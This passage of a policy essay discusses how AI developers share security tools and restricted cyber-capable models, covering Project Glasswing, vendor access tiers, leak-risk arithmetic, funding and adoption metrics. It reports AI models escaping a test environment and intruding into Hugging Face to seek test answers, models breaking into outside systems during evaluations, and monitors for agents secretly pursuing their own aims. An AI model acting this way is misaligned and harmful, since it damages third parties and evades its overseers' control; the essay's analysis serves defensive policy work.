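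Cloud companies perhaps have the best claim to access. A company that stores model weights for four developers can protect all four by installing the detector once, and its contracts with them already make it accountable. Open-source maintainers do important work but don't need the detector's rules to do it.

Deciding whether to give outside evaluators access is harder, because a developer needs their criticism but also has to trust their systems. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, all six happened in the environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. A developer should check an evaluator's environment as carefully as its own, though the location of these incidents doesn't show who was at fault. If evaluators work on the owner's machines,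 they can test the rules without getting their own copy.

### Whether to help careless or foreign rivals

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. In a given year, thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the first developer's model and a 30% chance of stealing the second's. The chance that they steal at least one is about 34%. If the first developer halves its own risk, the total falls to about 32%. If it instead helps its careless rival do the same, the total falls to about 19%. Helping the rival therefore reduces the total risk about eight times as much, which benefits everyone whom a thief might attack with a stolen model, including the first developer.

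This argument also applies across borders, since a criminal group could do as much damage with a Chinese model as with an American one. The United States followed similar reasoning after the Soviet Union broke up. It paid to help Russia secure its nuclear weapons and materials because it worried about who else might get them.

However, giving a rival free security research and software helps it compete, and the rival may neglect its own security if it expects others to help.

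Better security can also hide what a developer is doing. Isolated networks, smaller teams and close monitoring of staff protect against theft, but they make it harder for employees to raise an alarm and for outside researchers and governments to find out what the company is building. Rivals may regret sharing their security work with a developer if it helps conceal that the developer is training a recklessly dangerous model or breaking an agreement to limit training.

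When the rival is in the same country, the owners can deal with much of this by setting conditions on access. The rival could agree to admit an independent evaluator, protect employees who report dangers and pay for part of the work. The owners would still have to comply with competition law, so they should offer the same terms to every developer.

Such conditions would be very hard to enforce in China. An American company couldn't easily inspect a Chinese developer or sue it for passing the rules on. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the rules could end up with some of the hackers they are meant to catch.

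There may also be less to gain from giving access to Chinese developers. Some of them publish their weights, and the public gets little from making theft harder a few weeks before publication. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that open-weight models are "almost as good as frontier models". Kurtz has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells protection against such models, but if he is right, thieves have even less reason to steal unreleased weights.

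The case for giving restricted tools to Chinese developers is weak at present. There is a much stronger case for publishing standards they can follow and for warning them about a serious flaw in software that everyone uses. The case for giving them restricted tools would become stronger if a Chinese developer trained a model it considered too dangerous to release, because theft would then be the main way for criminals to get the model.

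### Matching access to risk

A developer that has decided to help someone still has to choose how much access to give. Differential access is a strategy for AI models with cyber skills that aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It has three levels:

- **Promote Access** is for low-risk capabilities. The developer releases them openly or encourages defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who the applicants are and controls what each of them can use.
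- **Deny by Default** is for the riskiest capabilities. Only a few selected defenders get them, although others may benefit indirectly. A government could, for instance, use a powerful model to test hospitals' defences without giving the hospitals the model.

The right level also depends on how securely a defender can use the capability and how much other people rely on that defender. A large cloud company does well on both. A water company may be just as important but have only two IT staff, so it might be better to give the capability to a supplier that looks after hundreds of water companies.

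One security tool can need all three levels. The owners of the theft detector could publish its code, manage access to its rules, and restrict the list of disguises that still get past it to the few engineers working on them.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a similar scheme for the international network of government AI safety institutes. The British and American institutes would share information with the network by default, unless it could include a company's proprietary information, or could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. They would keep such information from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one at a time.

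| Thurnherr's tier | Examples | Similar material in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident | A public security standard |
| "Gray Area" | Early research results, detailed methods for bringing out dangerous capabilities | Methods for testing a theft detector |
| "High Trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, access to unreleased models, model weights | A developer's unrepaired weaknesses |

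The scheme is useful because it also accounts for harm to trust. If an institute shares a developer's information too freely, the developer may stop supplying it. A company that gives its detection rules to the British institute should therefore specify whether the rest of the network may see them.

Thurnherr mostly sorts information rather than recipients, so a careless institute gets the same material as a careful one unless someone makes an exception. The ratings are also one author's provisional judgements about broad categories. For example, an incident report might be very sensitive when it names the company but quite harmless once someone has removed the details.

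### Project Glasswing

The largest test of restricted access so far has involved AI models themselves. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company wanted defenders to use the model before attackers had anything similar.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also partners, although they develop competing models. All three sell access to Claude through their cloud services, which made them easier to trust than a rival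 with no such ties.

Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days and published its first results after 45, in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

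Fixing open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them (14%). Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they didn't have time to write fixes. Companies that used a public Claude model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

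In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received the model too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

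These choices made Anthropic very influential. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might be better placed to do this work in the medium term. An independent body would also make sense for security tools, since their owners will often be deciding which of their competitors get access.

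The blogger claudenews (2026) reports in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* that partners had verified 129,000 flaws by October, but points out that verifying a flaw doesn't fix it. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company started a free scanning service for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help defend critical infrastructure.

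### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three access tiers for professionals who need fewer restrictions. Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and developing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
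| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main checks | Identity or business details, basic login security | Also background checks, controlled devices and proof of relevant work | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence it accepts. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these can still qualify with two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a recent client reference, among other things. Organisations only have to attest that they have the required security controls, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

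Members can normally use the models only to protect their own organisation. A firm that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic generally keeps members' data to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a violation. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. The programme's guide describes no independent appeal and no fixed expiry date.

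### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added further tiers for people who could prove they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Adults and organisations can apply for Blue, which makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for Red. It relaxes the safeguards on more capable models and adds specialised cyber models, although the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Members may not resell their access or extend it to customers.

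Individuals have to prove who they are and secure their accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes OpenAI's government ID check and its requirement, from 1 September, for a hardware-backed login key. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October. A login key stored on a phone doesn't count, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy from the device.

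Vetting has also gone wrong in this programme. OpenAI found a technical error in its identity checks and removed access from the people affected, who had to reapply under the current requirements with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A researcher could lose access in the middle of a project without having done anything wrong.

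OpenAI's help pages give no figures for flaws found or fixed, so they are more useful as an example of vetting than as evidence of results. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work only alongside other safeguards.

### How leak risk grows

If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

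1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Recipients | If each has a 2% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |

The risk of a leak is therefore moderate with ten recipients, and a leak is more likely than not with fifty. With 200, about the size of Glasswing after its June expansion, the owner should assume that the material will get out within a year. The risk grows with time in the same way, so ten recipients that keep the material for two years have a 33% chance of leaking it.

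One careless recipient can add as much risk of a leak as many careful ones. If ten recipients each have a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. If one of the ten has a 20% chance instead, the total rises to 33%, because that recipient adds as much risk as 11 careful ones.

The formula can also help the owner decide whether to add one more recipient. Suppose a leak would do $100 million of damage. An eleventh careful recipient raises the yearly chance of a leak by about 1.6 percentage points, an expected cost of $1.6 million, so the owner should admit it only if the benefit is greater. A fifty-first adds only about $0.7 million, because a leak is already likely with fifty recipients. The owner therefore also has to ask whether the whole group is worth an expected loss of $64 million a year.

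Real recipients aren't fully independent. If several of them rely on the same supplier, one intruder may get into all of them at once, and a capable thief will look for the weakest member of the group. The 2% figure is also only an assumption. Counting organisations can be misleading too, because each may have hundreds of people who could leak material.

The reported leak of access to Mythos Preview shows why the wider count matters. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to the model the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was, partly from information about Anthropic's practices leaked from another company. The Next Web adds that the users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

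The group had used the model regularly but reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The access seems to have come through a supplier, so Anthropic's careful choice of partners would have done little to prevent it. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, and a theft of the weights would have been more serious.

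David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. If 2,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a chat group's success in getting access is weak evidence of that.

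Anthropic later limited Specialized Access to 25 users per organisation, which is a sensible response to this kind of risk, but 200 organisations at that limit would still give 5,000 people access. Owners of security tools should count everyone who can reach the material, including contractors, and prepare a replacement before a leak.

### When safeguards block the defenders

Restricting access too tightly can also do harm. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open models. It reached some internal datasets and stole credentials. The company's security team caught it and wanted to use AI to work out what the agent had done.

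According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), investigators first tried leading commercial models. They had to submit large amounts of real attack data, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and stolen credentials never left the company's systems. Forlini's Fortune article, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), reported the same obstacle.

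On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and the models escaped the test environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face. The attacking models therefore had fewer restrictions than the models available to the victim. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, after the investigators had found another way.

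Hugging Face doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards. It advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and test it before an emergency. That is good advice, but only organisations with enough staff and computers can follow it. Access programmes should also approve likely victims in advance, because even a quick two-day review is far too slow when an intrusion spreads over a weekend.

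If a restricted security tool, such as the theft detector, needed permission from its owners' server each time it started, an outage or a disputed licence could leave it unusable during a theft. Recipients should be able to run it offline, and they need an emergency contact who can approve more access at any hour.

### What carries over to tools and designs

A company that offers a model online usually keeps it on its own machines or a cloud partner's, so it can see how customers use the model and cut them off in minutes. A security tool or chip design normally goes to the recipient as a copy. The owner can withhold updates but can't take back the copy. Checking recipients before release therefore matters more for tools and designs than for online models.

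A dishonest recipient could attack someone with Mythos but not with a rate limiter. The main danger with the limiter is that a thief will study its private settings. When choosing who gets a defensive tool, the owner should therefore worry less about what applicants intend to do with it and more about how well they protect it.

Monitoring is also harder to justify between rivals. Anthropic can reasonably ask to keep records of how customers use its model, but a developer that shares restricted files with a rival should ask only for a list of who has opened them, not for the rival's traffic records.

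Other practices carry over well. Both companies grant more access for riskier work, and both require separate permission to serve customers. Anthropic also limits the number of users in its higher tiers. Glasswing's slow progress with open-source fixes shows that recipients need enough staff to act on what they get. A small company may not be able to use a complicated tool unless the developer also sends an engineer to help.

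Perhaps the most useful practice is to share results instead of the tool that produces them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a suggested fix, and can't direct the model themselves. The owners of the theft detector could run it as a service for small developers and send them alerts without revealing the rules. The developers would have to trust the service with their traffic. A thief could also open an account and send disguised files to see which ones caused an alert, so the service would have to limit this kind of testing.

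Similarly, a company can sell a finished product without sharing its design. A chip maker can sell a tamper-resistant module to a hundred customers without showing them where the sensors are, although a customer may still take one apart.

### An access agreement

Suppose A, B and C decide to give their detection rules to a fourth developer, D. A workable agreement could contain these terms:

| Subject | Term |
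|---|---|
| Purpose | D may use the rules only to detect theft from its own machines and to improve the detector |
| People | Up to 25 named employees may open the rules, using hardware login keys |
| Onward sharing | D may not pass the rules on without written approval, and contractors need their own approval |
| Logging | D records who opened which version and lets an outside auditor check the records |
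| Leaks | D reports a suspected leak within 24 hours |
| Expiry | Access lasts 12 months, and renewal requires a new security check |
| Appeal | Someone who took no part in the original decision reviews a refusal or withdrawal within 14 days |
| Publication | The owners publish the rules after two years unless an independent reviewer approves a six-month delay |

The owners could give each recipient a slightly different copy, for example by adding harmless extra rules. If a copy turned up online, they could tell whose it was. This would work less well against a thief who stole two copies and compared them.

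D has to stay protected when its access expires. Its engineers won't forget what they have read, and switching off the detector on the last day would expose D's weights. The agreement could let D run the existing version for another 90 days while it renews its access or installs something else. The yearly check would still be worthwhile because it lets the owners remove people who have changed jobs and stop supplying a recipient whose security has got worse.

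The owners also need to be able to suspend access immediately if they suspect a leak. They should tell D the reason unless that would spoil an investigation, and the appeal should start the same day. If they made a mistake, as OpenAI did with its identity checks, they should restore access without making D apply again.

Two years is a guess at how long keeping the rules secret will be useful. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so restrictions on a model's cyber skills may be useful for even less time. If a leak is confirmed, the rules should be published sooner, because once thieves have them, secrecy mainly hurts the developers that were never allowed to see them.

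## Paying for shared security work and checking that it is used

Companies A, B and C paid for their theft detector because each of them wanted it. Defences against the most capable states are harder to fund, because they cost a developer more than it gains from them. Someone else then has to contribute, and that funder usually has a say in who owns the result, whether outsiders may see it and how long it is maintained.

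### Six ways to pay

| Source | Who controls the result | Must anyone release it? | Who pays for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry dues | The member companies | Only if the members agree | The members, for as long as they stay |
| Philanthropy | Usually the recipient, within the donor's terms | Often, unless release would be dangerous | Usually nobody once the grant ends |
| Government research grants | Usually the university or company that does the work | Depends on the agency's terms | Usually nobody once the grant ends |
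| Joint public-private facilities | The government, often with a private operator | Rarely, if the work is classified | The government, if the budget survives |
| Procurement | The supplier, unless the contract transfers its rights | No, unless the contract requires it | The buyer, until the contract ends |
| Mandates | Each company that has to comply | No, though inspectors may see it | Each company, for as long as the rule applies |

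These terms are typical, and the parties can change most of them. A funder that wants a public tool should ask for one before the work starts, because the recipient has little reason to agree afterwards. ARIA, a British government research funder, sets out its approach to intellectual property in the call for proposals for its cybersecurity programme.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has paid for

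Meserole told Congress in June that the Frontier Model Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. He was probably referring to the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in October 2023. The other donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

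The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first paid for new ways to evaluate what models can do and how dangerous they are, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Researchers could study only models already deployed, which left out the unreleased ones that thieves may want most.

In its second round, the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them.

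| Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Cyber skills of AI, and of people who use it | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Biology and experimental science | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse |
| Behaviour and oversight of AI agents | Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, SecureBio, University of Toronto |
| Language models' safeguards against attackers | FAR.AI |

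None of these projects seems to be building a defence that a developer could put around its weights. Apollo Research comes closest, with monitors for AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, since a developer may have to treat its own model as an insider threat. The projects match the AI Safety Fund's call for cybersecurity proposals, *RFP* (2024), which mainly sought tests of how well AI can attack computers and how much it helps human attackers. Those tests can show a developer which models need the most protection, but someone still has to build it.

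The fund's terms on release were good. Its call for proposals favoured open-source licences, and applicants who wanted to restrict access had to justify the restriction. The fund also promised not to reject proposals because they criticised its donors.

The terms were worse for upkeep, because the call limited each grant to one year and $600,000. If a security engineer costs $400,000 a year, two maintainers who each spend one day a week on a tool cost $800,000 over five years, which is more than the largest grant available to build it.

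The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an organisation that the developers support now decides who gets money to study their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Shared software for checking attestation reports would fit that description well.

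Some other grants are closer to what developers need. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* funds infrastructure that secures frontier AI, including formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. The Linux Foundation's $12.5 million programme supports upkeep by helping open-source maintainers deal with the large number of flaws that AI tools report to them (Almeida, 2026).

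### Government grants and pooled funds

In June 2026, the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a research programme for universities. Each project will get roughly $750,000 to $3 million for one year, according to Granted AI, a website about grants. The two agencies will govern the programme together with CAISI, and a non-profit will administer it. Participants are expected to share their results with one another, "preferably through open-source licensing approaches", according to Granted AI. Because open release is only a preference, a developer outside the group might never get access to a useful result.

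Rivals can also put money into a fund that none of them controls. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes a British fund that pools money from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several governments. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million. The projects study alignment, or how to make AI systems act as people intend, but a security fund could work in the same way. If a government institute chose the projects, no company could easily steer the money towards tools that suit its own systems.

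### Nevo's national programme

Some defences are too expensive for any of these funds. Gekker and colleagues propose public-private partnerships in which the government and developers jointly fund security that no organisation could achieve alone. The government could pay for measures that companies can't justify commercially, share classified intelligence about threats and adapt its staff vetting to AI companies. The agenda's disclosure statement lists these partnerships among the recommendations that could expand the market for Irregular's services.

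Nevo divides the work among agencies in more detail. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate it over two to three years. In the table, CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency, not the 2015 law with the same initials.

| Work | Who would lead it | What they would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Software audits | NSA and CISA | Methods for finding flaws in source code and finished programs, for frontier developers and large cloud companies |
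| Safer software | DARPA | Tools that rewrite insecure code, and formal verification that non-specialists can use |
| Chip security | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Research on confidential computing and on resistance to physical attack |
| Supply chains | Commerce Department | A map of suppliers, components and shipping routes, with alternatives for risky ones |
| Staff vetting | CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency | A screening process for people with sensitive access |
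| Access controls | CISA and CAISI | Guidelines and technical help |
| Secure data centres | Defense or Energy Department, after a study with CAISI | Small pilot sites, then full-scale SL5 facilities |
| Attack tests | NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA | Exercises every three months against important AI systems |
| Threat intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Regular and emergency warnings |

The data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. The chip research would aim for components that work in realistic tests, so manufacturers would still have to turn them into products. Better staff vetting might require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

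The programme pays for security tools without requiring anyone to use them. Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 and to decide later whether to require it, reward it or leave it to the companies. This avoids slowing developers down before the need is clear. But the model weights could remain poorly protected even if the agencies delivered every item in the table, because installing the tools would take more time and money.

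### Objections to public money

If Congress provided the money in January 2027 and agencies took 18 months to write requirements and choose contractors, construction would start in mid-2028, probably too late for the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029. Agencies should therefore start with what they already have, such as audit methods they can release and anti-tamper technology they can license.

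In Nevo's attack tests, agencies would use unpublished software flaws and spying techniques that they may want to keep classified, so a developer might learn that it had failed without learning exactly how. Nevo proposes faster security clearances for key staff, but these may not help the foreign engineers who have to write the fix. Agencies could give cleared staff the full account of an attack and tell everyone else only what to change, as long as the change doesn't reveal the attack.

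A new president or Congress may cancel the programme, and Congress has struggled even to renew the 2015 law on sharing threat information. Nevo's plan is partly protected against cancellation because most of its parts would be useful without the others. The exception is the full-scale data centres, which would provide no security if left half-built.

Government funding for this work could subsidize rich companies, since frontier developers can afford to pay for much of it themselves. Suppose a thorough security tool costs $100 million, is worth $15 million to each of five developers and saves the public $60 million in expected harm. The developers would pay at most $75 million between them. If the government contributes $30 million, each developer pays $14 million, and the public gets $60 million of protection for $30 million. If the government pays the whole $100 million, the public loses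 $40 million overall and the developers get $75 million of security for free.

The government should therefore pay only enough to get the tool built, and only if all five companies pay their share and agree to release whatever is safe to publish. The companies have reason to understate what the tool is worth to them, so the government will probably pay somewhat too much, but that may still be better than having no tool.

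### Rules that make developers pay

Governments can also require developers to buy or build better security. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that these systems depend on a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks and ways to enforce the rules, and that fewer companies comply if any of these is weak. They then compared four approaches for AI.

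| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A new law covers every high-risk developer, and a new institute in the Commerce Department inspects them | High | High | High |
| Federal purchasing | Developers must get security authorisation before federal agencies can use their AI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and lists the companies that pass an outside audit | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
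| Voluntary collaboration | Companies choose their own measures, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on measured outcomes at AI companies, but their reasoning is sound. A purchasing rule affects only developers that want federal business, and some will give up that business if the rule is too strict. An industry consortium has even less power over its members. Mitch and colleagues think a mandate has the best chance of protecting models from hostile states, but it would also cost the industry the most.

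The White House budget office could introduce purchasing rules without a new law. That would let the government find out which requirements work before Congress imposes them on everyone, though a later administration could remove the rules just as easily.

A mandate to limit outbound data wouldn't directly make developers share anything, but if they all had to comply by the same date, they would have a strong reason to split the cost of one rate limiter. The regulator could encourage this by accepting an openly released tool as one way to comply. It should still allow other ways, so that one flaw doesn't expose every developer.

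### What companies have promised and what they have requested

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) names Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the signatories. TechInformed later counted more than 150 signatories. The list OpenAI published includes every one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members except Meta.

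OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that can't afford it. It also asks them to strengthen existing channels for threat warnings, speed up trusted access programmes and punish attackers. It says frontier developers should provide "significant funding" and share tools and threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers.

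The letter contains no sums, deadlines or named tools, and it doesn't mention sharing with rival developers, so signing it commits a company to very little. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority* that EU law already requires the reporting the companies are requesting.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers, the services that run models, the businesses that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they control. It cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. OpenAI's earlier blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed strengthening CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

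These are requests for government action, but OpenAI could act on some of them without waiting for a law. It has already made some commitments, including $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak programme, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Priority groups include water systems, electricity grids, small banks and open-source maintainers. Outsiders can check this commitment because it has an amount and a target date. But it is a discount on OpenAI's own product, and recipients may need to find more money when the credits run out.

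OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* explains the design of its automated system for finding, checking and fixing software flaws, and what the company learned from building it. Any developer, including OpenAI's rivals, can copy the approach without asking for permission or waiting for a new law.

Joint letters would be easier to judge if each signatory separated its own commitments from its recommendations for everyone, as Anthropic's scaling policy does, and listed what it would release, to whom and by when.

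### How to tell whether a release worked

Signatures are easy to collect, and download counts can be misleading. A company that rebuilds 200 test machines ten times a day may download the same program 2,000 times daily without using it on any real system. A frontier developer may download it once, review the code and run its own copy on every machine that holds model weights.

The August letter suggests better measures, including how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. The owners of a tool such as the theft detector could ask each recipient for five results.

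| Measure | What to report | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment in production | Whether the detector runs on live systems | The company counts a trial as full use |
| Coverage of critical systems | The share of routes out of the weight-holding machines that it monitors | A high percentage hides one open route |
| Time to patch | Days from the report of a flaw until every copy has the fix | An average hides the slowest machines |
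| Independent attack tests | The share of attempted thefts that it stops | The company limits what the testers may try |
| Cost to productivity | Working time that researchers lose | The company asks only staff whom the tool rarely affects |

A developer that monitors 49 of its 50 outbound routes has 98% coverage, but a thief can still use the unmonitored one. The developer should therefore report what it has left uncovered and why, at least to the tool's owners.

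Average patching times can mislead in a similar way. If a developer fixes nine machines in two days each and the tenth in 92, its average is 11 days. An intruder could still have used the flaw on the tenth machine for three months, so the slowest time is more informative.

Shared security projects also need to measure how long users take to install a fix, separately from how long it takes to write one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of joint work on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that websites use. The security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. Website owners still had to install the new version, and how quickly they did so would be a better measure of success than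 its release date.

Attack tests need enough attempts to be convincing. A theft method that works a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. The testers should have time to study the detector and change their methods, as a real thief would.

If a security tool takes up 20 minutes of an eight-hour day for each of 500 researchers, the company loses about 4% of their time, the equivalent of 21 full-time researchers. A developer that knows this figure can compare it with the protection the tool provides, and the tool's maintainers can look for ways to reduce the lost time. Anthropic could help other developers by publishing the productivity losses it measured in its isolated prototypes.

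### How much adoption anyone has measured

There seem to be no published figures on how many frontier developers use a defence that a rival released, or on how much of their critical infrastructure it covers.

OpenAI's account of its Defense Factory describes a security sprint involving more than 250 people and charts the serious flaws that staff marked as fixed over five weeks. OpenAI warns that marking a fix "complete" doesn't mean anyone has independently verified it on live systems. The account names Cloudflare, Ramp and Google as exploring the same approach, but doesn't show that any of them has adopted OpenAI's design.

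Uber's figures for its agent-monitoring tool cover only use within Uber. Gekker and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have a major effect on cybersecurity in the coming year, while only 37% had a process for evaluating AI security. That suggests many organisations aren't ready to choose a shared tool, let alone measure how well it works. The agenda also lists cost, limited staff and the difficulty of fitting a tool into existing systems as barriers that can prevent adoption even when a fix is available.

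### What embedded evaluators could check

Most of the useful measures depend on records that a developer won't publish. An outside evaluator who worked inside the company for several months, with access similar to an employee's, could check them directly:

- Compare the list of machines running the detector with network records of every machine that holds weights.
- Follow a sample of reported flaws until the fix is running on live machines.
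- Look for exceptions, such as a team that switched the detector off to meet a deadline and never switched it back on.
- Send out a harmless file that resembles model weights, without warning the security team, and see whether anyone responds to the alarm.
- Ask researchers how much time they lose and whether they have found ways round the controls.

The evaluator could then publish a few results, such as the slowest patch time and whether any route was still unmonitored, without revealing where the weak points were. The company could remove details that would help an attacker, but it shouldn't be able to remove a result just because it is embarrassing.

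Evaluators would add some risk, because a spy could bribe or impersonate them. They should therefore work on the company's machines and have no access to the weights. They would also need help from specialist attackers to test the defenses, since a detector could be running everywhere and still fail to stop an attack by a state.

In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its own teams to test its defences. Such tests can find serious weaknesses, but outsiders can learn how well the defences performed only if the testers may publish their results. A company can also end the testing when it dislikes the findings. The mandate that Mitch and colleagues describe would include government inspections, independent attack tests and protection for employees who report violations, and a developer could not cancel any of them.
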